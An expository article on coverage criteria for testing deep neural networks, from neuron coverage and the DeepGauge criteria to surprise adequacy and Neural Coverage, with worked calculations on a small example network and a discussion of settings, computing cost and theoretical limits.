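# Test coverage as a signal of misbehaviour in deep learning systems

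## What engineers look for when they test a neural network

Test coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests exercises. Programmers use it to find code that no test has run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks, the trained systems that recognise images and speech and steer experimental cars. It counted the neurons that a set of test inputs activated, instead of lines of code, and called the resulting percentage neuron coverage (NC). *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on the subject from the next seven and a half years.

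It is far from obvious that tests which reach more of a neural network find more of its mistakes. Coverage is attractive because people believe they do, as many programmers believe about tests of ordinary code.

### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which does a simple calculation. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation for those inputs. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the pixel values of a photograph, each layer passes its outputs to the next, and the last layer produces a score for every possible answer, such as "cat" or "truck".

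A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. In an image classifier, the early layers tend to detect edges and colours, and the later ones combine these into noses, wheels or headlights, although Pei and colleagues warn that one cannot always match a neuron to a feature with a name. A neuron whose activation is zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so Pei and colleagues treat an active neuron as roughly analogous to an executed statement in a program.

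### Code coverage in ordinary software

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage, also known as decision coverage, is the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that occur during the tests. For example, a billing program might add a service charge when a party has more than ten guests, and make no other decision. A single test with twelve guests runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because the test never skips the charge. Adding a test with four guests would bring it to 100%.

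Coverage is worth measuring because tests can't expose a mistake in a line they never run. If the line that adds the charge is wrong and no test has more than ten guests, every test will miss the mistake. Pei and colleagues give an extreme example, a bug that is reached only when an input equals one particular value out of some four billion. Random testing would almost never trigger it, but a coverage report would show that the branch hadn't run. Running a line doesn't prove it correct, though, because it can give the right result for the values in the tests and the wrong result for others.

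Low coverage is a warning, but software engineers disagree about whether high coverage is a good sign, even for ordinary programs. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and scored each suite by how many mutants it detected. A mutant here is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more mutants, but they also contained more tests. When they compared only suites of equal size, the correlation dropped, typically to between low and moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, on a scale where 1 means that coverage and detection rank the suites identically. With suites scored by their share of all detectable mutants, the correlation for Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft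 documents, fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), with Holmes as a co-author, objected to comparing suites of equal size in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, because developers don't aim for a fixed number of tests. Such comparisons can also hide a relationship. If nearly every suite of a given size catches a fault, coverage has little variation to correlate with, so the coefficient is small however strong the underlying relationship. In an experiment with 231 real faults, they built test sets by adding a test only if it raised coverage. These sets detected the faults more often than random sets of the same size. This can be reconciled with the result of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who themselves recommend coverage for finding under-tested code, because coverage can be a decent guide to which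 test to add next and still be a poor measure of a finished suite's quality.

### Why the idea needs changing for a network

Ordinary code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network, because the code that runs the network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and practically every input runs the same lines. When Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the Python code for each network, and a single input was enough for most of them.

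The same ten inputs activated a much smaller share of the neurons. In three small networks that read handwritten digits, between 25.7% and 33.1% of neurons passed the chosen threshold. In three large classifiers for ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, the figure was between 0.3% and 1.5%. Pei and colleagues take this as clear evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure of how thorough a test set is. The results do show that code coverage is uninformative here, but they are much weaker support for neuron coverage, since the percentages depend on the threshold and can rise without the tests becoming more thorough.

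The deeper difficulty is that a network's behaviour depends on its learned weights. A programmer can point to the line that causes a bug in the billing program and fix it, but when a classifier labels a frog as a ship, there is usually no such line, because the mistake comes from thousands of weights acting together. Neuron coverage therefore lacks the logical guarantee that makes code coverage attractive. The frog photograph may activate only neurons that earlier, correctly labelled photographs had already activated, so neuron coverage would not reveal the mistake.

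Detecting a network's mistakes also takes effort. A crash is easy to notice, but a classifier always produces an answer, and a wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody supplies the correct label. Labelling photographs of animals is tedious, and labelling in other fields takes an expert. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble telling a harmful file from a harmless one without running it, and running it safely is slow. They fed the same input to several networks trained for the same task and looked for disagreement, which requires less labelling but misses any mistake that all the networks share.

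Much of the interest in coverage comes from the cost of labelling. An engineer may have a million unlabelled photographs and the money to label a thousand. Computing which neurons an input activates requires no label, so if activations helped predict which inputs the network gets wrong, the engineer could spend the budget on those. Methods that rank inputs for labelling, such as *CertPri* (2023), are motivated by this shortage of time and human effort.

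### Misbehaviour and unusual inputs

Misbehaviour means an output that is wrong by the task's own standard. Guo and colleagues use "inference error" for much the same thing, a deviation of the output from the expected result for a given input. For a classifier, this is a wrong class. For a network that steers a car, it is an angle too far from the correct one, and the tester has to set the acceptable margin. In one *DeepXplore* example, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when given a slightly darker version of the same image. Developers also use "faults" more broadly to include mistakes in the model's code or badly chosen training settings, which can cause misbehaviour.

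A single image classifier is enough to show the kinds of input that matter here. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck, ship and frog.

- **Natural errors** are unaltered inputs from the same source as the training data that the network gets wrong. The classifier labelled 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, which leaves about six errors in every hundred. One of them was a plain picture of a frog that it labelled a ship.
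- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs** come from a source that differs from the training data. A picture of a dinosaur is one, since CIFAR-10 has no dinosaur class. So is a picture of a familiar object under unfamiliar conditions, such as a cat in an image far brighter than any in training.
- **Adversarial inputs** are inputs that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets them wrong. An attack program might take a truck photograph that the classifier labels correctly and work out a change to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice, that turns the answer into "plane".

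Papers differ on whether adversarial inputs count as OOD inputs. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as one type of OOD input, as do Guérin and colleagues. Separating the two is safer when studying misbehaviour, because an adversarial input causes an error by definition, while the network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly.

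A classifier can still be right about an altered image. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs by a factor of two, the classifier got 80.4% of them right. At a factor of three it got 55.2%, and at four 37.9%. Treating every image brightened by a factor of two as an error would therefore be wrong about four times out of five. The dinosaur is an exception, because a classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for. Adversarial attacks can fail too. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) discusses an entire test set of adversarially altered images that the network classifies as it did before the alteration.

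A network can classify an unusual input correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats detecting errors and detecting unusual inputs as separate but related problems. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, one that rejects every out-of-distribution or adversarial image and accepts every ordinary one, in 54 combinations of network and unusual data. Even where the unusual images all belonged to unknown classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because it accepted the ordinary images that the network got wrong. On altered images it did worse, and it also rejected many correct answers. The exact share depends on the mix of ordinary and unusual images, but a detector of this kind will always miss some errors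 if the network makes any on ordinary images.

According to Kim and colleagues, work on coverage testing has concentrated on adversarial inputs and has hardly examined other inputs that a network gets wrong. A coverage criterion that responds to attacks may do so because attacked images produce unusual activations. An ordinary-looking image that the network misclassifies, such as a typical photo of a frog, may not produce them.

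### From coverage to misbehaviour

The reasoning behind coverage testing goes roughly like this:

1. Adding new inputs to a test set raises its coverage.
2. The new inputs have therefore exercised internal behaviour that no earlier input exercised.
3. Untested behaviour is where undiscovered mistakes are likely to be, so the new inputs are more likely to expose misbehaviour.

Few papers argue for the whole chain of reasoning that links greater coverage to more errors. Guo and colleagues describe this link as the field's underlying assumption, and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls it implicit. *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the criteria as attempts to expose erroneous behaviour by activating parts of the network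 that earlier tests left inactive.

Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Ordinary test pictures rarely activate both together, so if the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, random testing will probably never reveal it. The example illustrates how behaviour can go untested, but it is a poor argument for neuron coverage, which counts each neuron separately. A test set with one ordinary face and one red car already covers both neurons, so adding the clown would not raise the score for either. Whether an input produces "new internal behaviour" depends on the coverage criterion, and researchers have since proposed many others.

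Even with a better criterion, the claim that untested behaviour is likely to be wrong needs empirical evidence. Coverage measures whether an input differs from what the test set already contains. The calculation does not use the correct label, which is needed to determine whether the output is wrong.

Engineers use coverage as a signal of misbehaviour in different ways, and each use needs its own evidence. One use is to judge whether a test set has exercised enough of the network or testing should continue. This requires test sets with higher coverage to be better at exposing misbehaviour. The size of the test set confounds that comparison, as it does for ordinary code. Kim and colleagues regard it as fundamental to any coverage criterion that adding a test never lowers the score, so adding inputs can raise coverage even if the network handles them all correctly.

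Engineers also use coverage to guide the creation of test inputs. A program alters an existing image, keeps the altered versions that raise coverage, and repeats the process. This is worthwhile only if the search finds more misbehaviour, or more varied misbehaviour, than it would without the coverage signal. Finding thousands of errors does not by itself show that coverage helped, since the alterations alone may be enough to cause them.

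The most demanding use is to flag individual inputs, either to warn that an output may be wrong or to choose which images to label. This requires evidence that separates the inputs the network gets wrong from those it gets right. Coverage in the strict sense is awkward for this purpose because it is a property of a set of inputs. An image may raise coverage if it is tested first but add nothing if it is tested last, even though the network gives the same answer both times. Some methods instead score each input by how far its activations lie from those of the training data. This score does not depend on test order, but it still measures how unusual the input is rather than whether the network gets it wrong.

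## How coverage of a neural network is computed

To measure coverage, an engineer needs a list of things to cover and a rule for deciding when each one is covered. In ordinary code, the list can be the program's statements or branches. A neural network has no obvious equivalent, so researchers have invented many coverage criteria. Guo and colleagues list 48 for feedforward networks alone, the kind in which signals run from input to output without looping back. Experiments repeatedly use a handful of these, most of them from 2017 and 2018.

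### A network with four neurons

The calculations below use a made-up network. Neurons A and B form one layer and pass their activations to C and D in the next, and an output layer classifies each photograph as "cat" or "truck". C computes B − A/2 and D computes (A + B)/2. All four neurons use the ReLU function, which changes negative results to zero. The network was trained on four photographs, and three more are available to test it.

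| Photograph | A | B | C | D | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cat 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cat |
| Training cat 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | cat |
| Training truck 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | truck |
| Training truck 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | truck |
| Test 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | cat |
| Test 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | truck |
| Test 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | truck |

Every neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 4 on the training photographs. The engineer starts with tests 1 and 2, which keep all activations within that range. The engineer then adds test 3, which raises A's activation to 7 and makes the sum inside B negative, so B outputs zero.

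In the formulas below, T is the test set, N is the set of neurons, and a(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of elements in it.

### Neuron coverage

For neuron coverage, the list is simply the neurons. A neuron counts as covered once its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

NC(T) = |{n in N : a(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

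With a threshold of 2, test 1 covers B, C and D, and test 2 adds A. Coverage is then already 100%, so test 3 can't raise it, however strange it is. With a threshold of 3.75, only A and B are ever covered, and coverage is 50% with or without test 3.

A neuron counts as covered if it exceeds the threshold on at least one test input, but the formula that Pei and colleagues printed, and Harel-Canada and colleagues reprinted, has the symbol for "for all" in place of "at least one". Read literally, it would require a neuron to exceed the threshold on every test input. In the example, with a threshold of 2, B and D pass on both of the first two tests, but only D passes on all three, so running the third test would lower coverage from 50% to 25%. Pei and colleagues can't have intended that, and they write "for at least one input" when they describe their experiments. *Testing Deep Neural Networks*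 (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) define the criterion the same way. The worked example in the *DeepXplore* paper fits both readings, because it has only one input, a red car that activates five neurons out of eight (62.5%).

Layers often produce values on very different scales, which makes a single threshold awkward. Pei and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling each layer, separately for every input:

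scaled activation = (activation − lowest in layer) / (highest in layer − lowest in layer)

The most active neuron in a layer always gets 1 and the least active gets 0. In the four-neuron network, tests 2 and 3 therefore become identical, with A and D at 1 and B and C at 0, even though A's original value rises from 4 to 7 between them.

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected to scaling activations by the highest and lowest values in the layer for each image. Those values change between images, so a scaled activation of 0.3 can represent different raw activations. They also objected to using one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons have large, steady activations and others have small ones, so a threshold that the first group passes on nearly every image may be too high for the second group to reach.

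### The DeepGauge criteria

Ma and colleagues proposed instead to compare each neuron's activation with its range on the training data. They run the training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activations, low(n) and high(n). They call the range between these limits the neuron's "major function region" and everything outside it the "corner-case region". The full distribution of each neuron's activations would be better, but they judged that it would take too much computation for a network of practical size.

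K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is the criterion they built for ordinary behaviour. It splits each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σ over all n (number of n's sections that at least one x in T reaches) / (k × |N|)

With k = 2, each of the four neurons has two sections, one from 0 to 2 and one from 2 to 4, for a total of eight. Tests 1 and 2 reach both sections of A and C but only the upper sections of B and D, so coverage is 6/8, or 75%. Test 3 reaches the lower section of B, which raises coverage to 87.5%. Test 3 also produces an activation of 7 in A, but this adds no coverage because 7 is outside both sections.

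Test 3 alone covers three sections, while test 1 alone covers four. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) pointed out this oddity in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. A single input scores 1/k if every neuron stays within its training range and less if any neuron leaves it, so an unusual input can score lower than an ordinary one.

Two other criteria respond only to values outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) gives every neuron two targets, one above its highest training activation and one below its lowest. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) keeps only the upper target. If H is the number of neurons that at least one test pushes above high(n), and L is the number that at least one test pushes below low(n), then:

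NBC(T) = (H + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = H / |N|

Tests 1 and 2 score zero on both boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. Test 3 pushes A past its upper limit of 4, which raises boundary coverage to 1/8 (12.5%) and strong activation coverage to 1/4 (25%). All four lower limits are zero and a ReLU neuron can't output less than zero, so half the boundary targets can't be covered and boundary coverage can't exceed 50% in this network. Ma and colleagues found that the lower regions of real networks were generally harder to cover than the upper ones, and they suspected ReLU was the cause.

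The range of activations seen in training is only a rough guide to a neuron's ordinary behaviour. On the training photographs, A was always either 0 or 4. An activation of 2 would be new, but it would leave boundary coverage unchanged because it falls inside A's "major function region". Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) make a similar criticism in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They would expect mistakes where activations fall in a sparsely populated part of the range, but such activations don't cross its limits.

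Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) does without training ranges and uses rank instead. A neuron counts as covered once it has been among the k most active neurons in its layer:

TKNC(T) = |{n in N : n is in the top k of its layer for at least one x in T}| / |N|

With k = 1, test 1 covers B and C, and test 2 covers A and D, which brings coverage to 100%. The most active neurons on test 3 are A and D again, so coverage doesn't change, even though A reached 7. Like k-multisection coverage, this measure mostly reflects the network's ordinary behaviour, because on every input some neuron must be the most active in its layer.

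Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns (TKNP), the distinct combinations of leading neurons across all the layers. Test 1 produces the pattern B then C, test 2 produces A then D, and test 3 repeats A then D, so the count stays at two. In a large network, nearly every input can produce a new pattern, which makes the measure practically a count of the test inputs. When Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ordinary photographs through VGG-19, an image classifier with about 16,000 neurons, they got 4,999 patterns, even with k = 1.

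### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a demanding standard for ordinary code, and avionics guidance applies it to the most critical software. Suppose the billing program adds its service charge only if the party is large and the diners aren't staff. MC/DC requires tests that produce at least one bill with the charge and one without, and that show each condition can change the outcome while the other stays the same.

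Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Their sign-sign coverage applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if the earlier neuron's sum changes sign between them, no other neuron in that layer changes sign, and the later neuron's sum changes sign too. Coverage is the share of pairs that some two tests cover. The example has four pairs: A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. Neither A nor B changes sign between tests 1 and 2, so coverage starts at zero. Between tests 1 and 3, B and C turn negative while A stays positive, which covers B–C and raises coverage to 25%. No two tests can cover the pairs ending in D, because D averages two numbers that are never negative.

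Value-sign, sign-value and value-value coverage replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value, and the tester must define "large". Sun and colleagues also allow groups of neurons instead of single neurons. They prove that a test set with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, because a neuron that changes sign must be positive on one of the two tests. A test set with full neuron coverage may still lack full sign-sign coverage.

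### Surprise adequacy and surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo thought that counting neurons discarded too much information. For example, boundary coverage records that neuron A's activation exceeded 4, but not whether it reached 4.1 or 400. They therefore give each input a continuous score, called its surprise adequacy, and then compute coverage from these scores.

**The activation trace.** An activation trace is the list of activations that an input produces in a chosen set of neurons. In the first layer of the example, the traces of the three tests are (1, 4), (4, 3) and (7, 0). The engineer also records the trace of every training input. For a classifier, the engineer compares a new input's trace with those of the training inputs that the network puts in the same class. The cat traces are (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the truck traces are (4, 0) and (4, 4). If the network classifies a frog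 as a ship, the engineer compares the frog's trace with the ship traces.

**The likelihood-based score (LSA).** One way to score surprise is to ask how common such a trace was in training. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each training trace and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new trace. If K is the bump, α(x) is the trace of input x, and the class has M training inputs x₁ to x_M, then:

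LSA(x) = −log( (1/M) × Σ over i of K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) )

The negative logarithm makes the score rise as the density falls. In the example, K is a bell curve with a width of 1 in each direction. Test 1 is one unit from the cat trace (0, 4) and far from the other cat trace, so the density there is about 0.048 and the score is 3.03. Test 2 scores 3.01 for much the same reason. Test 3 is three units from the nearest truck trace, so the density there is only about 0.0009 and the score is 7.03.

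Density estimation works badly with very long traces. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that a loss of numerical precision made the calculation infeasible over all of a network's neurons, so they use one layer at a time. They also leave out neurons whose activations barely vary over the training data, because these add computing time but little information.

**The distance-based score (DSA).** The other score needs no density. It begins with the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the same class. From that training trace, it then takes the distance to the nearest one in any other class:

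DSA(x) = (distance from x to its nearest neighbour in the same class) / (distance from that neighbour to the nearest trace in another class)

Test 1 is 1 unit from the cat trace (0, 4), which is 4 units from the truck trace (4, 4), so its score is 0.25. Test 2 is 1 unit from the truck trace (4, 4), which is 4 units from a cat trace, so its score is also 0.25. Test 3 is 3 units from the truck trace (4, 0), which is 4 units from the cat trace (0, 0), so its score is 0.75.

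Dividing the distance by the gap between classes gives it a scale. A distance of three units matters much more when cats and trucks are four units apart than when they are a hundred apart. Dividing by this gap also limits the score to classifiers. A network that predicts a steering angle has no classes, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only the likelihood-based score for driving networks.

**From scores to coverage.** Surprise coverage divides the scores between zero and an upper limit U into n equal intervals, or buckets, and counts the buckets that contain a test:

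SC(T) = (number of buckets containing the score of at least one x in T) / n

With U = 8 and n = 4, tests 1 and 2 both have likelihood-based scores between 2 and 4, so coverage is 25%. Test 3 scores between 6 and 8, which raises coverage to 50%. With U = 2 and n = 4, distance-based coverage also rises from 25% to 50%. On this view, a good test set ranges from inputs much like the training data to very unfamiliar ones.

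The upper limit is needed because surprise has no natural maximum. A picture of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise score for an animal classifier, but it is of little use for testing one. The choice of limit can also change the coverage result. If the engineer lowered it from 8 to 6 for the likelihood-based score, test 3 would fall beyond the last bucket and coverage would stay at 25%. Each test can fill only one bucket, so filling 1,000 buckets takes at least 1,000 tests, whereas criteria that count covered neurons can need fewer tests than neurons because one input can cover many at once.

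### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues' criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the activations in each layer spread out over the test set and how strongly the neurons' activations vary together. It has no list of targets to cover. They wanted to avoid dividing activations into sections and buckets, and to avoid treating neurons as independent.

The spread of one neuron is its variance, the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. For two neurons, the covariance is the average of one neuron's distance from its mean multiplied by the other's. It is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and a neuron's covariance with itself is just its variance. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up all m² covariances, ignoring minus signs, and divides by m² so that big layers don't swamp small ones. The total over the layers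 is the coverage:

NLC(T) = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σ over i and j of |cov(i, j)|

On tests 1 and 2, A has a variance of 2.25 and B of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.75. The absolute value of the covariance counts twice, once for A with B and once for B with A, so the sum is 4 and the layer contributes 4/4 = 1. The second layer adds 0.77, for a total of 1.77. Adding test 3 raises the first layer's contribution to 4.22 and the second's to 0.93, for a total of 5.15. The total isn't a percentage, and no particular value indicates that testing is complete.

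Variance can also fall when a test set grows. Adding test 3 lowers the variance of D from 0.25 to 0.22, and running test 2 a second time would lower the variance of A from 6 to 4.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the value only when it increases, but the final figure can then depend on the order of the tests.

### The results side by side

| Criterion | Tests 1 and 2 | With test 3 |
|---|---|---|
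| Neuron coverage (threshold 2) | 100% | 100% |
| K-multisection coverage (2 sections) | 75% | 87.5% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0% | 12.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0% | 25% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Top-1 patterns | 2 | 2 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0% | 25% |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage (limit 8, 4 buckets) | 25% | 50% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage (limit 2, 4 buckets) | 25% | 50% |
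| NLC | 1.77 | 5.15 |

Test 3 raises seven of the ten figures, but not all for the same reason. Boundary coverage rises because A reached 7, while k-multisection coverage rises because B was zero, an ordinary value for B. If B had been 3, boundary coverage would still have risen, but k-multisection coverage would have stayed at 75%.

### The settings an engineer has to choose

Computing coverage requires first deciding what counts as a neuron. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 in DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 in what they describe as the same network. The difference probably comes from convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the whole image. One can count the filter once, or once for every position. Either method is defensible, but 60% coverage under one is a poor predictor of coverage under the other.

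Neuron coverage can vary widely with the threshold. Usman and colleagues measured ResNet20, a classifier for small photographs, on its standard test set and found neuron coverage of 99.2% with a threshold of 0.5 and 14.0% with 0.75. Researchers commonly try thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, but there is no accepted way to choose one.

The number of sections matters nearly as much. For LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Usman and colleagues report a k-multisection coverage of 95.0% with 10 sections per neuron and 60.2% with 1,000. Each input reaches at most one section of a neuron, so covering all k sections takes at least k inputs. Ma and colleagues used up to 10,000 sections on a set of 10,000 digits, and full coverage at that setting would have required each digit to fall in a different section of every neuron.

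Top-k coverage should rise with k, since a neuron in the top 2 is also in the top 3. On LeNet-1, Ma and colleagues found that it rose from 61.5% for k = 1 to 86.5% for k = 2 and 92.3% for k = 3. Usman and colleagues list 88.6% for k = 10 and 1.0% for k = 1,000 on their own LeNet-1. Their definition rules out such a drop, so at least one of those two figures must be mislabelled or wrong.

Boundary coverage as defined has no setting to choose, but Ma and colleagues also tried moving the limits outwards by half a standard deviation and by one standard deviation of each neuron's training activations, to ignore activations that only just cross the original limits. On ordinary test digits, the boundary coverage of LeNet-4, a slightly larger relative of LeNet-1, fell from 9.1% with no margin to 0.7% with the smaller margin and 0.3% with the larger, so most of the neurons that had crossed a limit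 had evidently not gone far beyond it.

Surprise coverage requires the most choices from the engineer, who must pick a layer, an upper limit and a number of buckets. The likelihood-based version also needs a width for the kernels in the density estimate and a cut-off for excluding neurons that hardly vary. Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose the layers and limits by hand. They used 1,000 buckets throughout and set the upper limit for the likelihood-based score at 2,000 for a digit classifier, 100 for a photograph classifier, and 150 and 5 for two driving networks. The choice of layer can reverse the result. On the digit classifier, one type of adversarial image was more surprising than ordinary images in the earlier layers but less surprising in the last hidden layer.

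Yuan and colleagues found the limit and the number of buckets hard to tune separately, so they fixed the width of a bucket instead and reported how many buckets a test set filled, with no upper limit. The only remaining setting is the width, which strongly affects the count. On a photograph classifier, the standard test set filled 196 buckets that the training data did not fill when the width was 1, and 7 when it was 100.

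Guo and colleagues list 48 criteria and mark only boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and NLC as having no settings. Two coverage figures for any one of the other 45 are comparable only if they were computed with the same settings.

### Computing cost

| Criterion | Preparation on the training data | Work for each new test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | None | One comparison per neuron |
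| K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | One pass to record each neuron's range | A comparison or two per neuron |
| Top-k coverage | None | Ranking the neurons in each layer |
| Top-k patterns | None | The same ranking, then a search through earlier patterns |
| Sign-sign coverage | None | Comparison with every earlier test, over all pairs of neurons |
| Surprise coverage, both versions | One pass to store every trace | Comparison with the stored traces, usually those of one class |
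| NLC | Optional | Updating an m × m table for each layer |

For the simple criteria, running the network takes most of the computation if the coverage code is efficient. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the published code they examined looped over neurons. Testing guided by these criteria spent over 80% of its time calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well, made them more than 100 times faster.

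Surprise coverage is slow to compute on a large dataset even with better code, because it compares every new test input with a store of traces that grows with the training set. For networks trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to compute distance-based surprise coverage for one test set, compared with several minutes for criteria that need a small, fixed amount of computation per input. When they computed the likelihood-based version on adversarial images, some values in the density calculation became infinite.

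A later variant of surprise coverage stores an average trace and a table of covariances for each class, rather than every trace, and measures how far a new trace lies from the average. This is faster but uses more memory, which grows with the number of classes times the square of the number of neurons. For 1,000 classes and the 27,560 neurons that Yuan and colleagues count in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, that is about 760 billion numbers. Yuan and colleagues could not run this variant on ImageNet either.

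NLC has a milder form of the same problem. Each update changes all m² covariances in a layer of m neurons, so the computation grows with the square of the layer's size, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as proportional to the number of neurons. A layer of 2,000 neurons has four million covariances, which a graphics processor handles easily, but a layer of 100,000 would have ten billion.

Sign-sign coverage takes a lot of computation because it works on pairs of tests. A set of 10,000 inputs contains about 50 million pairs, and computing the coverage means checking each one against every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Usman and colleagues put the MC/DC criteria in a separate module of their software for this reason, and paired whole groups of neurons to make large networks manageable. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their comparison because they found it computationally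 infeasible on modern networks.

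## Theory: what a rise in coverage can and cannot show

Some limits of coverage follow from the definitions alone, so no experiment can remove them. They restrict what an engineer can conclude when new tests raise coverage.

### Properties expected of a criterion

In ordinary software testing, a coverage criterion sets requirements for a test set, and coverage is the share of them that the set meets. Kim and colleagues argue that criteria for neural networks should keep three properties that follow from this definition: monotonicity, order independence and a known maximum.

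Monotonicity means that adding tests never lowers coverage. If f(T) is the coverage of test set T, then

f(X) ≤ f(Y) whenever Y contains every test in X

Adding tests can't lower coverage, because later tests don't undo what earlier ones exercised. If coverage could fall, an engineer who saw it drop after adding tests wouldn't know whether something had gone wrong or the test set had just grown.

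Order independence means that the same tests give the same coverage figure in any order. Without it, two test sets may differ in coverage only because of the order in which their tests were run. A known maximum gives the engineer a target and a stopping point. Kim and colleagues concede that full coverage is rarely practical even for ordinary code, since some requirements are impossible to meet and others aren't worth the effort, but a known maximum still shows how much is left to cover.

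Criteria that count covered targets are monotonic, meaning that adding a test never lowers coverage, and their totals don't depend on the order of the tests. Both properties hold because the targets a test set covers are the union of those its tests cover. Sign-sign coverage works the same way, with pairs of tests in place of single tests. How much each test adds still depends on the order, so an engineer can safely compare totals but can't treat a test's contribution as a property of that test alone.

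A coverage criterion's maximum is useless if no test set can come near it. For example, a network with five layers of 100 neurons has ten billion conceivable top-1 patterns, far more than any test set will cover.

### Right and wrong answers can raise coverage equally

Under a monotonic criterion, adding an input either raises coverage or leaves it unchanged. For a rise to be a perfect signal of misbehaviour, coverage would have to rise for every wrong answer and for no right answer. The coverage calculation doesn't use the correct label, so nothing in it ensures this. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) make this point about their own criteria in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*.

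An error that adds no coverage is easy to construct. Suppose the four-neuron network answers "truck" when D exceeds C and "cat" otherwise, a rule that fits all seven photographs. The engineer has run tests 1 and 2 and now adds a photograph of a cat that produces activations of 3.9 in A and 3.2 in B. This makes C 1.25 and D 3.55, so the network wrongly answers "truck". None of the ten coverage figures calculated for this network rises. Every activation lies in a section that tests 1 and 2 have already reached, A and D have the highest activations in their layers, as in test 2, and no neuron changes sign. The surprise scores, 2.85 and 0.20, fall into buckets that are already filled. The unadjusted value of NLC, the criterion based on variances and covariances, would fall from 1.77 to 1.47.

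A test can add a lot of coverage even when the network answers correctly. Suppose test 3 is a photograph of a truck in glaring sunlight. The network correctly labels it a truck, and the photograph raises seven of the ten coverage figures. If the object in that same photograph were really a cat, the network's answer would be wrong, but the seven figures would rise by the same amounts.

Some criteria tend to give a photograph measured alone the same score whether the network gets it right or wrong. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that one test always covers exactly k neurons per layer under top-k coverage, so the measure can compare only sets of more than one test. K-multisection coverage has nearly the same problem, because one test usually covers one section of every neuron.

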